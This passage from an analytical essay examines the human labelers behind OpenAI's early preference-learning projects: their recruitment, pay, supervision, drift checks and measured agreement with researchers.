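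The Reddit result is harder to excuse. Some of the posters' own summaries were certainly bad, such as the musician's "Emma music gud yes very love magic". That summary was also much shorter than the 55 to 75 tokens of the model summaries that labelers saw. Stiennon and colleagues later found that Reddit summaries under 16 tokens were usually of low quality, and their filtering would have removed this one. With filtered posts and closely supervised labelers, simple copying rules did poorly in human evaluations on Reddit. The 2020 reward models scored the human-written summary above lead-3 in 56% to 63% of cases, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred it in 3%. The team changed both the summaries and the supervision, so their effects cannot be separated.

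Some preference for copying is probably reasonable. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people comparing two summaries from a supervised baseline chose the one that shared more word pairs with the post. Labelers did so 58% of the time and the researchers 62%. The difference is within the margin of error, and there is no sign that labelers favored copying more than the researchers did. The 2019 labelers may have had the same mild preference and applied it as a rule.

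### Labels gathered during training

Ziegler and colleagues thought that data quality was the limiting factor in their experiments and that collecting data online had lowered it. They had collected it online so that the reward model would keep up with the policy's changing texts. Christiano and colleagues had warned in 2017 that training a reward model entirely in advance "can lead to bizarre behavior". The blogger nostalgebraist quoted this warning in *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on OpenAI's summarization work, and was puzzled by it. A reader suggested that the 2017 system had lacked a KL penalty, and nostalgebraist agreed that this made sense. That can't fully explain the problem for summaries, since the 2019 policies had the penalty and their offline versions still did worse than the online ones.

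In an online run the policy wrote 2 million texts, and labels had to arrive on a schedule. Before the policy wrote its nth text, the system required at least

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number gathered before the run and N the total by its end. Halfway through, the last factor is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, so three quarters of the labels still to be gathered at the start had to be in. If they were not, training paused. The system sent out requests early enough that Scale AI always had at least 1,000 waiting.

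The researchers trained the reward model before the run and then retrained it 19 more times, after equal numbers of new labels. Labels arrived fastest early on, so roughly three quarters of the retrainings fell in the first half of the run. Each time, they started again from the original language model and trained once on all the labels collected so far.

Collecting labels during training made the system hard to build and debug. A fault in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it. Checking the labelers was a bigger problem. Labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy had written the texts, and by the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in label quality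 only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

The checks were also badly suited to catching this habit. Scale AI mixed in test items that all came from the starting model. That model was accurate when it copied, so a worker who always picked the copied summary would probably have done well on them. Once the policy had changed, workers could in principle tell test items from real ones, because the real ones were full of copied sentences.

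The researchers tracked progress during a run by showing labelers two texts from the starting model and two from the current policy, and counting how often the policy won. If labelers favored copying, the policy's win rate would rise as it copied more. The final evaluations used the same workforce, which Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous" because it shows only that the policy has learned to please those labelers. The researchers also labeled results themselves throughout the project, but they were uneasy about publishing their own judgments and included only the accuracy counts in the paper. Even they often disagreed about which of four summaries was best, so a labeler's strange choice did not stand out as an error.

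It is uncertain how much of this was due to online collection. The researchers had expected online collection to be essential, so they collected the offline labels with the same fast turnaround. Because the offline policy also learned from hurried labels, comparing the two policies shows only whether it helps to label the policy's own texts, not what slower, better-checked labels would have done.

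Online data collection seems to have helped with summaries. On Reddit, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results, which also gives 65% on news. With 1,024 posts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the two Reddit figures probably come from different evaluations. The researchers also reported that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On ROUGE, the online policy led by about 3 points on news and by almost nothing on Reddit.

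These results all rest on single training runs, and runs varied a great deal. On Reddit, the online policy trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Extra labels should not have made the policy worse, so that gap is presumably luck. The gap between the online and offline policies on Reddit is not much larger. Ziegler and colleagues said that the ROUGE difference might be mostly noise. They planned to use batch collection next, which would leave more time to check each set of labels.

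Online collection has since returned and become much more efficient. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the language model as each choice came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training on 200,000. They credit part of the gain to a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, which lets the system request the choices it is likely to learn most from. The 2019 system sampled from the current policy. Checking a tenth as many labels carefully would take much less work, but any system that learns from people's choices as they arrive still has to catch a careless labeler before the policy learns from that person's choices.

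## Who the labelers were

OpenAI found its labelers through a freelance marketplace and three labeling companies. It published the size of only one group, the 56 people who worked on WebGPT.

| Project | Source of labelers | Number | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and summaries, 2019 | Scale AI | Not published | Not published |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Not published; 36 thanked by name | By the hour |
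| Books, 2021 | Many of the 2020 labelers, and others | Not published; 42 thanked by name | By the hour |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Upwork, Surge AI | 56 | By the hour |

### Recruitment and numbers

In 2019, OpenAI got its labels through Scale AI, which taught the task to a few labelers it trusted and then gave most of the work to freelancers. Ziegler and colleagues gave no figures for either group. They noted that their label counts understate the amount of labeling, because Scale AI threw away the labels of people it rejected. On a short run, such as the 5,000 comparisons behind a style policy, finding good labelers could easily take more labels than the researchers used.

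Stiennon and colleagues hired people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labeling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge. They started with a small group, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote the instructions before hiring more. They also built their own website, with a profile for each labeler, instead of a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers pick up small tasks from many employers.

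Stiennon and colleagues did not publish the number of labelers for their 2020 summarization work. They thanked 36 contractors by name, after the word "including", so the list may be partial. The data they released has an anonymous code for each labeler. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) covers part of this data and includes labelers outside the 40 busiest, so the group had more than 40 people. The WebGPT team thanked 35 of its 56 labelers by name. If the 2020 list left out a similar share, the summarization group had nearly 60 people, but that is a guess.

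For the book project, Wu and colleagues used many of the same labelers. All were fluent in English, and most were native speakers. The team thanked all its labelers and named 42, including 18 who also appear in the 2020 list. These 18 had already been trained in what OpenAI's researchers meant by a good summary.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues started with Upwork and then turned to Surge AI, a third labeling company. Ten people from Upwork supplied about 25% of the data, and 46 from Surge AI about 75%. None of the labelers the team thanked by name appears in the 2020 list or the book project's list, so most of the group was probably new. The tasks were hard, and the labelers usually had an undergraduate degree or higher. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons add up to roughly 5,100 hours of work. To compare the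 model's answers with answers from Reddit, the team hired new people who did not know the detailed instructions.

### A survey of 21 people

The only demographic figures come from a survey that Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers. They published percentages, which convert into people as follows:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 13 women, 8 men |
| Nationality | 9 American, 6 Filipino, and one each South African, Serbian, British, Turkish and Indian |
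| Age | 9 in their twenties, 5 in their thirties, 5 in their forties, 2 in their fifties |
| Highest education | 3 high school, 12 undergraduate degree, 5 master's degree, 1 doctorate |
| Ethnicity | 9 White, 5 Southeast Asian, 2 Indigenous, one each East Asian, Middle Eastern and Latinx, 2 not listed |

Stiennon and colleagues surveyed their summarization labelers and received 21 responses. Of the respondents, 62% were women, 86% had a degree, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. The nationality percentages only fit 20 answers, so one person probably skipped that question. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that their labelers had varied backgrounds but were "more likely to be White and American", though neither White nor American respondents were a majority.

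Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. The survey was voluntary, and at most about half of the more than 40 labelers answered it. The team told labelers that the results would not affect hiring or firing. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the labels. The share of comparisons made by the six Filipino respondents, for example, is unknown and could be 10% or 60%.

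Even so, this is more than the other three projects published. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) surveys how natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025 describe the people who labeled their data. It uses a language model to record what each paper reports about labelers' pay, age, gender, nationality, education and political orientation, and it counts demographic information only if the paper gives numbers. By that standard, the 2020 paper reports age, gender, nationality and education, and the other three report no demographics. The WebGPT paper's remark about degrees would not count because it has no figures. None of the four papers gives a rate of pay or describes the labelers' politics.

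### Five people and half the data

The five busiest WebGPT labelers supplied about half of the data, so on average each contributed about ten times as much as one of the other 51. If the five also worked half of the hours, they averaged about 500 hours each, or 13 full-time weeks.

A few labelers also made a large share of the comparisons in the 2020 data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes an attempt to fit reward models to individual labelers, using the five busiest in the released training data, each of whom had made at least 5,373 comparisons. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* counts only comparisons between two summaries from supervised baselines. The 40 busiest labelers made 38,065 of these in the training data, and the top ten made 23,299, or 61% of that total.

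A reward model learns what share of judgments favored each text, but not who made them, so someone who makes ten times as many comparisons has ten times as much influence on that share.

Suppose WebGPT's five busiest labelers chose a detailed answer over a brief one 80% of the time, the other 51 did so 40% of the time, and each group made half of the comparisons. The reward model would learn that people prefer the detailed answer 60% of the time, compared with 44% if every labeler counted equally. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to write detailed answers, although most labelers preferred brief ones.

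*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* includes an experiment on OpenAI's released Reddit comparisons. The researchers replaced the choices of the ten busiest labelers with simulated ones, so that seven preferred longer summaries and three preferred shorter ones. They then trained a language model directly on these choices without identifying the labelers. It matched the choices of the seven 75% of the time and those of the three only 25% of the time. When the researchers gave the model a separate representation of each labeler, the figures rose to 89% and 94%. For labelers outside the ten, both versions matched their choices about 55% of the time. Because the disagreement was simulated, the experiment provides little evidence of how much OpenAI's labelers really differed.

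Having a few people do most of the labeling also has advantages, since someone with hundreds of hours of practice probably applies complicated instructions more consistently than someone with five. It was partly deliberate, at least in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest. But calling the data "human preference" overstates how broadly it represents people, because it depends so heavily on a handful of them.

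### Pay and job satisfaction

From 2020 on, OpenAI paid labelers for their time rather than by the task. Other projects often paid by the task. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers per task, as Amazon's policy requires. They aimed for $15 an hour, estimated actual earnings with a timing script, and paid bonuses to make up any shortfall. For *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, university students' pay depended on how many labels they completed.

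Labelers paid by the task earn more per hour if they work faster. At $2 a comparison, for example, someone who spends ten minutes on each earns $12 an hour, and someone who spends four minutes earns $30. Under such a scheme, a shortcut such as picking whichever summary copies the source would raise a labeler's hourly pay. Ziegler and colleagues suspected labelers of taking that shortcut in 2019, but they did not publish how Scale AI paid its freelancers, so it is unclear whether pay encouraged it.

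An hourly wage removes the reward for rushing, but it also pays people to work slowly. Stiennon and colleagues kept only labelers who met minimums for both speed and agreement with the researchers, so there was still some pressure to work at a reasonable pace. Hourly pay suited the later projects, whose tasks were long and uneven. In the book project, labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole novel. OpenAI did not test the two kinds of pay against each other, and the 2020 project also differed from the 2019 one in its instructions and supervision, so it is hard to say how much the wage contributed to better labels.

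Nakano and colleagues also surveyed their labelers about the job, once on demonstrations and twice on comparisons. Labelers rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements that the instructions were clear, the task was enjoyable, the task was repetitive, the pay was fair, and they were glad to have done it. The vast majority said they enjoyed the task, found the pay fair and were glad they had done it. A significant minority found the work repetitive.

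Each statement received 41 ratings over the three surveys. A person could answer more than one survey, and every rating counted equally, so the ratings came from between 14 and 41 people. The team surveyed only labelers who had completed at least 32 tasks, which is more than five hours of comparisons. This left out people who quit during that time, including those who left after the paid trial, who were probably the most likely to dislike the work or the pay. The ratings are therefore good evidence only that the people who stayed were content.

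The surveys also asked whether labelers had found any shortcuts for the task. This was a sensible question after the trouble with copying in 2019, but the team published only the ratings, not the written answers.

### Whose judgment the labels recorded

Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. For this purpose, a good labeler is one who chooses as the researchers would. It matters less that a few dozen people, mostly with degrees and all working in English, are a poor sample of humanity. But the standard then comes from nine authors at one company, who published no survey of themselves.

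They thought this was acceptable for summaries because it is fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good one, which seems a little optimistic. Labelers split four to three over the post about shopping for a wedding dress. About two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and readers with different backgrounds may disagree about what matters in those stories. The published figures cannot show whether the labelers' backgrounds led them to disagree.

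Stiennon and colleagues wrote that researchers' labels are probably not a suitable gold standard for tasks where people might disagree about what a model should do. They argued that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers. Wu and colleagues repeated the warning a year later, asking "what or who should we align our models to?"

WebGPT's labelers made more contestable judgments, rating how trustworthy each cited source was according to the researchers' instructions. Nakano and colleagues called the rules for these ratings a difficult judgment call and did not expect everyone to agree with them. They thought WebGPT had not picked up much of this nuance, but that such decisions would matter more as models improved.

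Hiring a wider range of people would not guarantee a wider range of judgments, because researchers also choose whom to keep. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, labelers had to agree with the researchers often enough to stay, so someone with a considered but different view of a good summary could fail just as a careless person would. Other teams used similar filters. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* accepted workers from only five English-speaking countries and kept those who seldom disagreed strongly with other workers and stayed within one point of an author's ratings on 17 test tasks. Such filters are useful when a task has a right answer, but when people reasonably disagree, the filters can remove the differences that a more varied group would bring.

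## How researchers trained and supervised the labelers

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers sent Scale AI a description of each task and relied on the company to train, test and dismiss the workers. From 2020 on, they did most of this themselves. They taught labelers on their own website, explained which summary they would have chosen and why, and checked the work throughout the project. Labelers' choices then matched the researchers' own much more closely, but much else had also changed, so supervision may explain only part of the improvement.

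### Scale AI's hidden questions

Because the 2019 instructions were brief, labelers learned much of the task from roughly 100 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues had labeled for Scale AI. For the style tasks, the researchers reported labeling about 50 and noted that the written instructions therefore did not completely define the task.

Scale AI tested its freelancers with hidden benchmarks, questions on which its trusted labelers had already agreed. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and used it to help decide how often to give them a benchmark. It removed freelancers who did badly, and sometimes compared labels with a small number of answers from the researchers. Questions on which several people agree tend to be easy, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a freelancer labels difficult questions carefully.

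The researchers measured the quality of the labels only after collecting them and training the policies on them. Five different labelers had answered 5% of the questions, and two researchers later answered a sample of 100 of these for comparison.

### The reversed reward

The error that made one policy write only sexually explicit text came in while the researchers were reorganizing their code. Any labeler could have spotted the result, since the instructions told them never to choose such text. The policy should have been maximizing r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], but in effect it maximized

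−r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

The reward had changed sign, but the penalty for drifting from natural language still worked, so the policy's text stayed fluent. According to Ziegler and colleagues, a reversed reward usually produces incoherent text.

The researchers later wished for something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production. Any labeler could then have halted the training while the researchers slept. In the 2019 system, a labeler shown four explicit continuations still had to pick one, and the system would have recorded that choice like any other.

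None of the later papers describes such a cord, though the 2020 website had space for labelers to raise concerns about a question. A cord would also be less useful with batch collection, because labelers do not see a policy's texts until its training run is over. WebGPT's labelers could flag questions that made no sense or should not be answered, but Nakano and colleagues removed the flags late in the project because they felt labelers overused them.

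### Training labelers in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves before they drafted the 2020 instructions. For the seven-point quality ratings, they rated some summaries, wrote the instructions, and had a few labelers try the task to find remaining problems. They also added answers to these labelers' questions.

New labelers started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers had to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement, but the researchers did not publish these thresholds.

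Labelers who passed then labeled large batches of comparisons, which supplied most of the data. Most comparisons got a single label, but 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see how often labelers agreed with one another. They called these rates crude measures of quality, which seems right. If a labeler answered 150 shared questions and agreed with others 72% of the time, that rate would have a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify a very weak labeler but not to rank those in the middle.

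The researchers showed labelers cases where they had disagreed with other labelers, to help them improve. They also occasionally did the comparisons themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them. From this they set a confidence threshold for each labeler, above which they expected to agree with the labels 80% of the time. When choosing between reward models, they used only labels above the threshold, but they trained the models on all the labels.

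The researchers fired the weakest labelers. The remaining labelers with lower agreement rates still seem to have been useful, because the reward model did not improve when the researchers left out their labels.

### Why batches helped

This kind of supervision would have been hard to fit into the 2019 schedule, when a label could enter training soon after a freelancer submitted it. With batch collection, no training run depended on incoming labels, so researchers had time to check them.

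In 2020, the team trained reward models on four successively larger datasets of about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. Before each new round, the researchers could find a labeler's mistakes, discuss them with that person and clean the data. Stiennon and colleagues attributed some of the improvement between rounds to cleaner data and better training settings.

### Checking for drift

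Over a long project, labelers may change how they judge summaries as they gain experience, and new labelers may bring different standards. Labels from different months would then reflect different ideas of a good summary, a problem Stiennon and colleagues called labeler drift.

To detect changes in how labelers judged summaries, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised baseline summary and a human-written one in most batches. They tracked how often labelers preferred each. Unlike the policy being trained, these two sources should stay the same from round to round, so a shift in the preference rate would suggest that the labelers had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

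This is reassuring, but the check could have missed a fair amount of drift in labelers' standards. The researchers replaced the supervised baseline several times, and a better baseline would win more often even if those standards stayed the same. The training data contain about 12,800 comparisons between the second baseline and human-written summaries, but only 438 for the third. With 438 comparisons and a win rate near one half, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a shift of three or four points could easily be mistaken for noise. The average could also stay steady if labelers drifted in opposite directions.

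People also change their minds without any lasting change in standards. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. These people were giving their own preferences, so labelers trained to a common standard would probably be more consistent.

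*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a labeler's state shifts during the work and that the resulting distortion carries over into the trained model. OpenAI's check was not designed to find this. For example, if labelers became less careful toward the end of every session, the share would look the same in every batch.

### How often labelers and researchers talked

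Stiennon and colleagues described a shared chat room where the 2020 labelers asked questions and discussed difficult comparisons with one another. The researchers also held office hours and "occasionally" had one-on-one video calls with labelers about points of disagreement. They gave no schedule and no count of the calls, so it is not possible to say how many hours a week they spent with labelers. They reported that labelers had worked thousands of hours and that ensuring quality had taken significant researcher time, and they listed this as a limitation of the work.

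Wu and colleagues followed a similar process for the book project, with many of the same people. They communicated "frequently" with labelers on Slack, though again they gave no schedule, and feedback went in both directions. They often had a second labeler review a task in detail, and the first labeler could reply. Labelers who were summarizing other labelers' summaries could comment on those too.

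WebGPT's labelers received a video and a detailed instruction document, then did a paid trial of a few hours. Nakano and colleagues checked the trial work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and assigned the same ones to all the labelers. At about 10 minutes each, these would take one person roughly 17 hours. If all 56 labelers had finished the set, their 5,600 judgments would have been about a quarter of the project's comparisons, so perhaps some did only part of it. Even a full set gives only a rough measure of one labeler, since the standard error for 100 comparisons is 4.3 percentage points at an agreement rate of 75%.

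| Project | Training | Checks during the work | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and summaries, 2019 | Short instructions and about 100 examples, through Scale AI | Hidden benchmark questions | Through Scale AI |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Paid training, with immediate feedback on some comparisons | Shared questions, comparisons by researchers, drift check | Chat room, office hours, occasional video calls |
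| Books, 2021 | Similar to 2020 | Often a review by a second labeler | Frequent Slack messages |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Video, instruction document, paid trial | About 100 comparisons also done by researchers | Three surveys |

Few projects have reported this much supervision. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveyed papers that introduced datasets and found that 18% reported training their labelers and 8% reported giving them feedback. The researchers suspected that both practices were more common than reported.

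Some of OpenAI's methods are still in use. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 labelers each judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80%, then pass a follow-up discussion. A short test like this keeps out careless people but also turns away many decent ones. Someone guessing would reach 80% less than 1% of the time, but someone whose true agreement rate was 75%, about what OpenAI's labelers achieved in 2020, would reach it only 41% of the time.

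*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 2022 work, which screened labelers for agreement with the researchers, with Anthropic's work that year. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and picked them largely for the quality of their conversations with the model. Under this approach, disagreeing with the researchers did not necessarily make someone a worse labeler.

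### Whether supervision made the data better

Stiennon and colleagues attributed their high agreement with labelers to their procedure as a whole. They named batch collection and a "hands-on relationship" with labelers as two changes they had made since 2019 to improve the data. But they also changed the labelers, the pay, the instructions, the number of candidates and the selection of posts, and their largest model was almost nine times the size of the 2019 one. They had no comparison group of unsupervised labelers, so the 2020 results can't separate the effects of these changes.

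In the book project, Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another less often when they thought the source text was less coherent. Summaries from the larger models of 2020 may have been easier to compare, or so uniformly good that choosing between them was harder.

Hiring alone can make a large difference to labelers' accuracy. In *LongEval* (2023), researchers asked people to detect errors they had planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers, even those with the platform's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90%, were right 62% of the time on a two-way question. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. OpenAI began hiring through Upwork in 2020, so some of its improvement may have come from finding better people. The comparison is only suggestive, since OpenAI's 2019 labelers came from Scale AI, not Mechanical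 Turk.

Screening labelers for reliability does not guarantee that they share the researchers' idea of a good summary. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) used a two-step test to select Mechanical Turk workers for judging summaries. The chosen workers agreed strongly with one another, but they matched expert judgments less well than the researchers had hoped and needed further training.

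The experiment in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) comes closest to isolating the effect of supervision. In this randomized trial, crowd workers wrote difficult questions for testing language models. Workers wrote better questions when they received repeated rounds of expert feedback and then had to qualify again. Asking workers to justify their answers did not help on its own. Feedback based on other crowd workers' assessments did not make the questions harder either, because those assessments were too inconsistent. These results support the 2020 decision to spend researchers' time on feedback, although writing a question is a different skill from comparing two summaries.

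*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes another experiment in training people who give preferences. One group learned to compare paths through a simple grid world by the total reward each path collected, and another by how far each path fell short of the best available behavior. A control group received training but learned neither rule. Participants taught a rule followed it more closely than the control group did. But the rewards learned from their choices were not always better, and the group taught to judge by total reward produced comparatively poor ones. So training can make labels more consistent without improving the resulting model.

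Researchers also disagree about how much accurate labels matter. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers could reverse a portion of the labels before the reward model got worse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model remained competitive when researchers replaced 25% of its labels with random ones, and its performance declined moderately at 50%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), however, reports that the final language model can be very sensitive to increases in label noise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which is about hidden test questions like Scale AI's, calls the link between label quality and model performance unclear.

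The effect of labeler mistakes probably depends partly on whether they are random or shared. Suppose careful labelers prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time. If a quarter of the labels become coin flips, A still wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 72.5% of the time. The reward model learns a smaller gap but still ranks A first. If instead 40% of labelers always pick B because it copies the source, A wins only 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of the time, and the reward model learns to score B slightly higher. More labels from the same people would reinforce the wrong ranking.

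The copying habit that Ziegler and colleagues suspected in 2019 was this second kind of mistake. Measuring agreement among labelers is a poor way to find it, because labelers with the same habit agree. Researchers can find it by doing the same comparisons themselves and asking labelers to explain their choices, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Their supervision was probably most valuable for catching such mistakes, though they never tested this separately.

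## How often labelers and researchers agreed

Agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. OpenAI's researchers measured it between labelers and themselves, between pairs of labelers, and sometimes between pairs of researchers. On Reddit summaries in 2019, labelers and researchers agreed 38% of the time. From 2020 on, they agreed between 73% and 77% of the time. Labelers improved, but the researchers also changed how they counted agreement.

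### How each project counted

In 2019, two people counted as agreeing if they picked the same text out of four, so random choices would match 25% of the time. In 2020, labelers chose between two summaries, so random choices would match 50% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues ignored how confident each person was and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other did not.

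How neutral judgments are counted can change the agreement rate by several percentage points. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs of answers. On 20 pairs, one person is neutral and the other is not. On the other 80, both take a side, and they match 64 times. Under the 2020 rule, their agreement is 64 out of 80, or 80%. Under WebGPT's rule, it is 64 plus 10 out of 100, or 74%.

### Agreement in 2019

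Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on two tasks, using 100 questions for each, all with texts from the starting model.

| Who chose | Cheerful text | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives agreement between researchers and labelers as 38% for cheerful text and 46% for Reddit summaries, but the appendix gives those numbers for agreement between two labelers. One version must be wrong, and the appendix is probably right because it lists every kind of pair with its margin of error. In both versions, labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another.

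If labelers judged as the researchers did but more carelessly, researcher-labeler agreement should fall between the other two figures. It does for cheerful text, but for Reddit summaries it is the lowest of the three, as one would expect if labelers shared a habit that the researchers did not. The suspected habit of picking copied sentences could explain this. The starting model copied only about 4% of its sentences on Reddit, but each question showed four summaries of about three sentences each, so up to two questions in five could have included a copied sentence. The 8-point gap is not much larger than its margin of error, though, so it may be due to chance.

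### Agreement in 2020 and 2021

Stiennon and colleagues took their main figures from comparisons between two summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, because the researchers had labeled more of these than any other kind. In these comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (± 4). For the whole training set, the team estimated labeler-researcher agreement at 73% (± 3), weighting each labeler by the number of comparisons they made. Labelers agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons.

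Labelers matched the researchers more often than the researchers matched one another, but the margins of error overlap, so the two rates may be equal. If labelers had been more consistent judges than the researchers, they should have agreed with one another more often than the researchers did, but on these comparisons two labelers agreed only 69% of the time.

The least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from one reinforcement learning policy at a high temperature, which makes word choices more random. The best labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a supervised baseline's summary and a human-written one. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest.

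Labelers also agreed less on summaries from the trained policy:

| Both summaries written by | Two labelers | Reward model and a labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline, 1.3 billion parameters | 69% ± 2 | 71% ± 2 |
| Supervised baseline, 6.7 billion | 71% ± 3 | 70% ± 1 |
| Policy trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 60% ± 6 | 62% ± 2 |
| Supervised baseline on news, 6.7 billion | 67% ± 4 | 67% ± 1 |

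The reward model in the table is the one with 6.7 billion parameters. The 60% is based on few shared comparisons, but a drop is expected because a trained policy writes summaries that are more alike and have fewer obvious faults, which gives people less to go on when choosing between them. Each further round of training therefore uses noisier labels.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues reported 74% agreement between researchers and labelers and 73% between labelers. In the book project, Wu and colleagues had two labelers read each of 40 books and rate summaries of it. The two labelers agreed on the relative quality of the model-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. The models were of two sizes and trained in several ways, so many pairs of summaries were probably easy to tell apart.

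### Correcting for chance

A common way to compare tasks with different numbers of options is to subtract the agreement expected from guessing and divide by the most that anyone could gain over guessing:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

For Reddit summaries in 2019, a researcher and a labeler agreed 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, that is (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.17.

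| Project | Who chose | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researcher and labeler | 38% | 0.17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, small baseline only | Researcher and labeler | 77% | 0.54 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, small baseline only | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, training set | Researcher and labeler | 73% | 0.46 |
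| Books, 2021 | Two labelers | Nearly 80% | Nearly 0.6 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Researcher and labeler | 74% | 0.48 |

On this scale, the researchers agreed with one another about equally well in 2019 and 2020, which suggests that judging summaries had not become much easier for them. The labelers rose from far below the researchers' level to about the same level. This is the best numerical evidence that OpenAI's labels improved between the two projects.

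The comparison has several weaknesses. From 2020 on, researchers kept only labelers who agreed with them often enough, which partly explains the high agreement. The formula also calculates chance agreement as if people guessed evenly among the options, which gives too low a figure if they favor one position on the screen. Even after the correction, best-of-four and best-of-two choices are not fully comparable.

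The same people can look more or less consistent when picking the best of four texts than when comparing pairs, depending on how the quality of the texts is spread. If two people both choose according to the 2019 reward formula, a text's chance of selection is proportional to e^r. When four texts have e^r values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the two people pick the same best text 61% of the time, for a score of 0.48 after correcting for chance. They agree on a random pair of the same texts 67% of the time, which corrects to only 0.33. With values of 27, 9, 3 and 1, the corrected score is 0.35 for best of four and 0.48 for pairs. This effect could account for a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between projects, but probably not for all of the rise from 0.17 to about 0.5.

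### Why researchers disagreed

Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that these questions have no clear right answer, especially when the texts are similar, as candidates from a single model often were. Stiennon and colleagues likewise said much of the noise arose because the comparisons were difficult and subjective.

When the 2020 researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements may have been slips, such as a reader missing an invented detail until a colleague pointed it out. Or discussion may have settled matters of taste by persuasion or compromise, in which case different researchers might have settled them the other way. The 95% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because researchers who have just discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently.

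*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a similar rise. Three annotators with PhDs independently ranked long AI-written research reports, then discussed their disagreements, and agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The benchmark leaves out pairs of reports whose scores were far apart, so the annotators mostly judged close calls.

If disagreements are mostly mistakes, a reward model trained on many labels can average them out and come close to what researchers would decide after discussion. But more labels won't let it predict which way a particular person will lean if the disagreements are mostly matters of taste.

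### How accurate a reward model could be

If two labelers agree 72% of the time, a reward model can still predict a labeler's choice more than 72% of the time, because a labeler who chooses carelessly adds noise that the model need not add.

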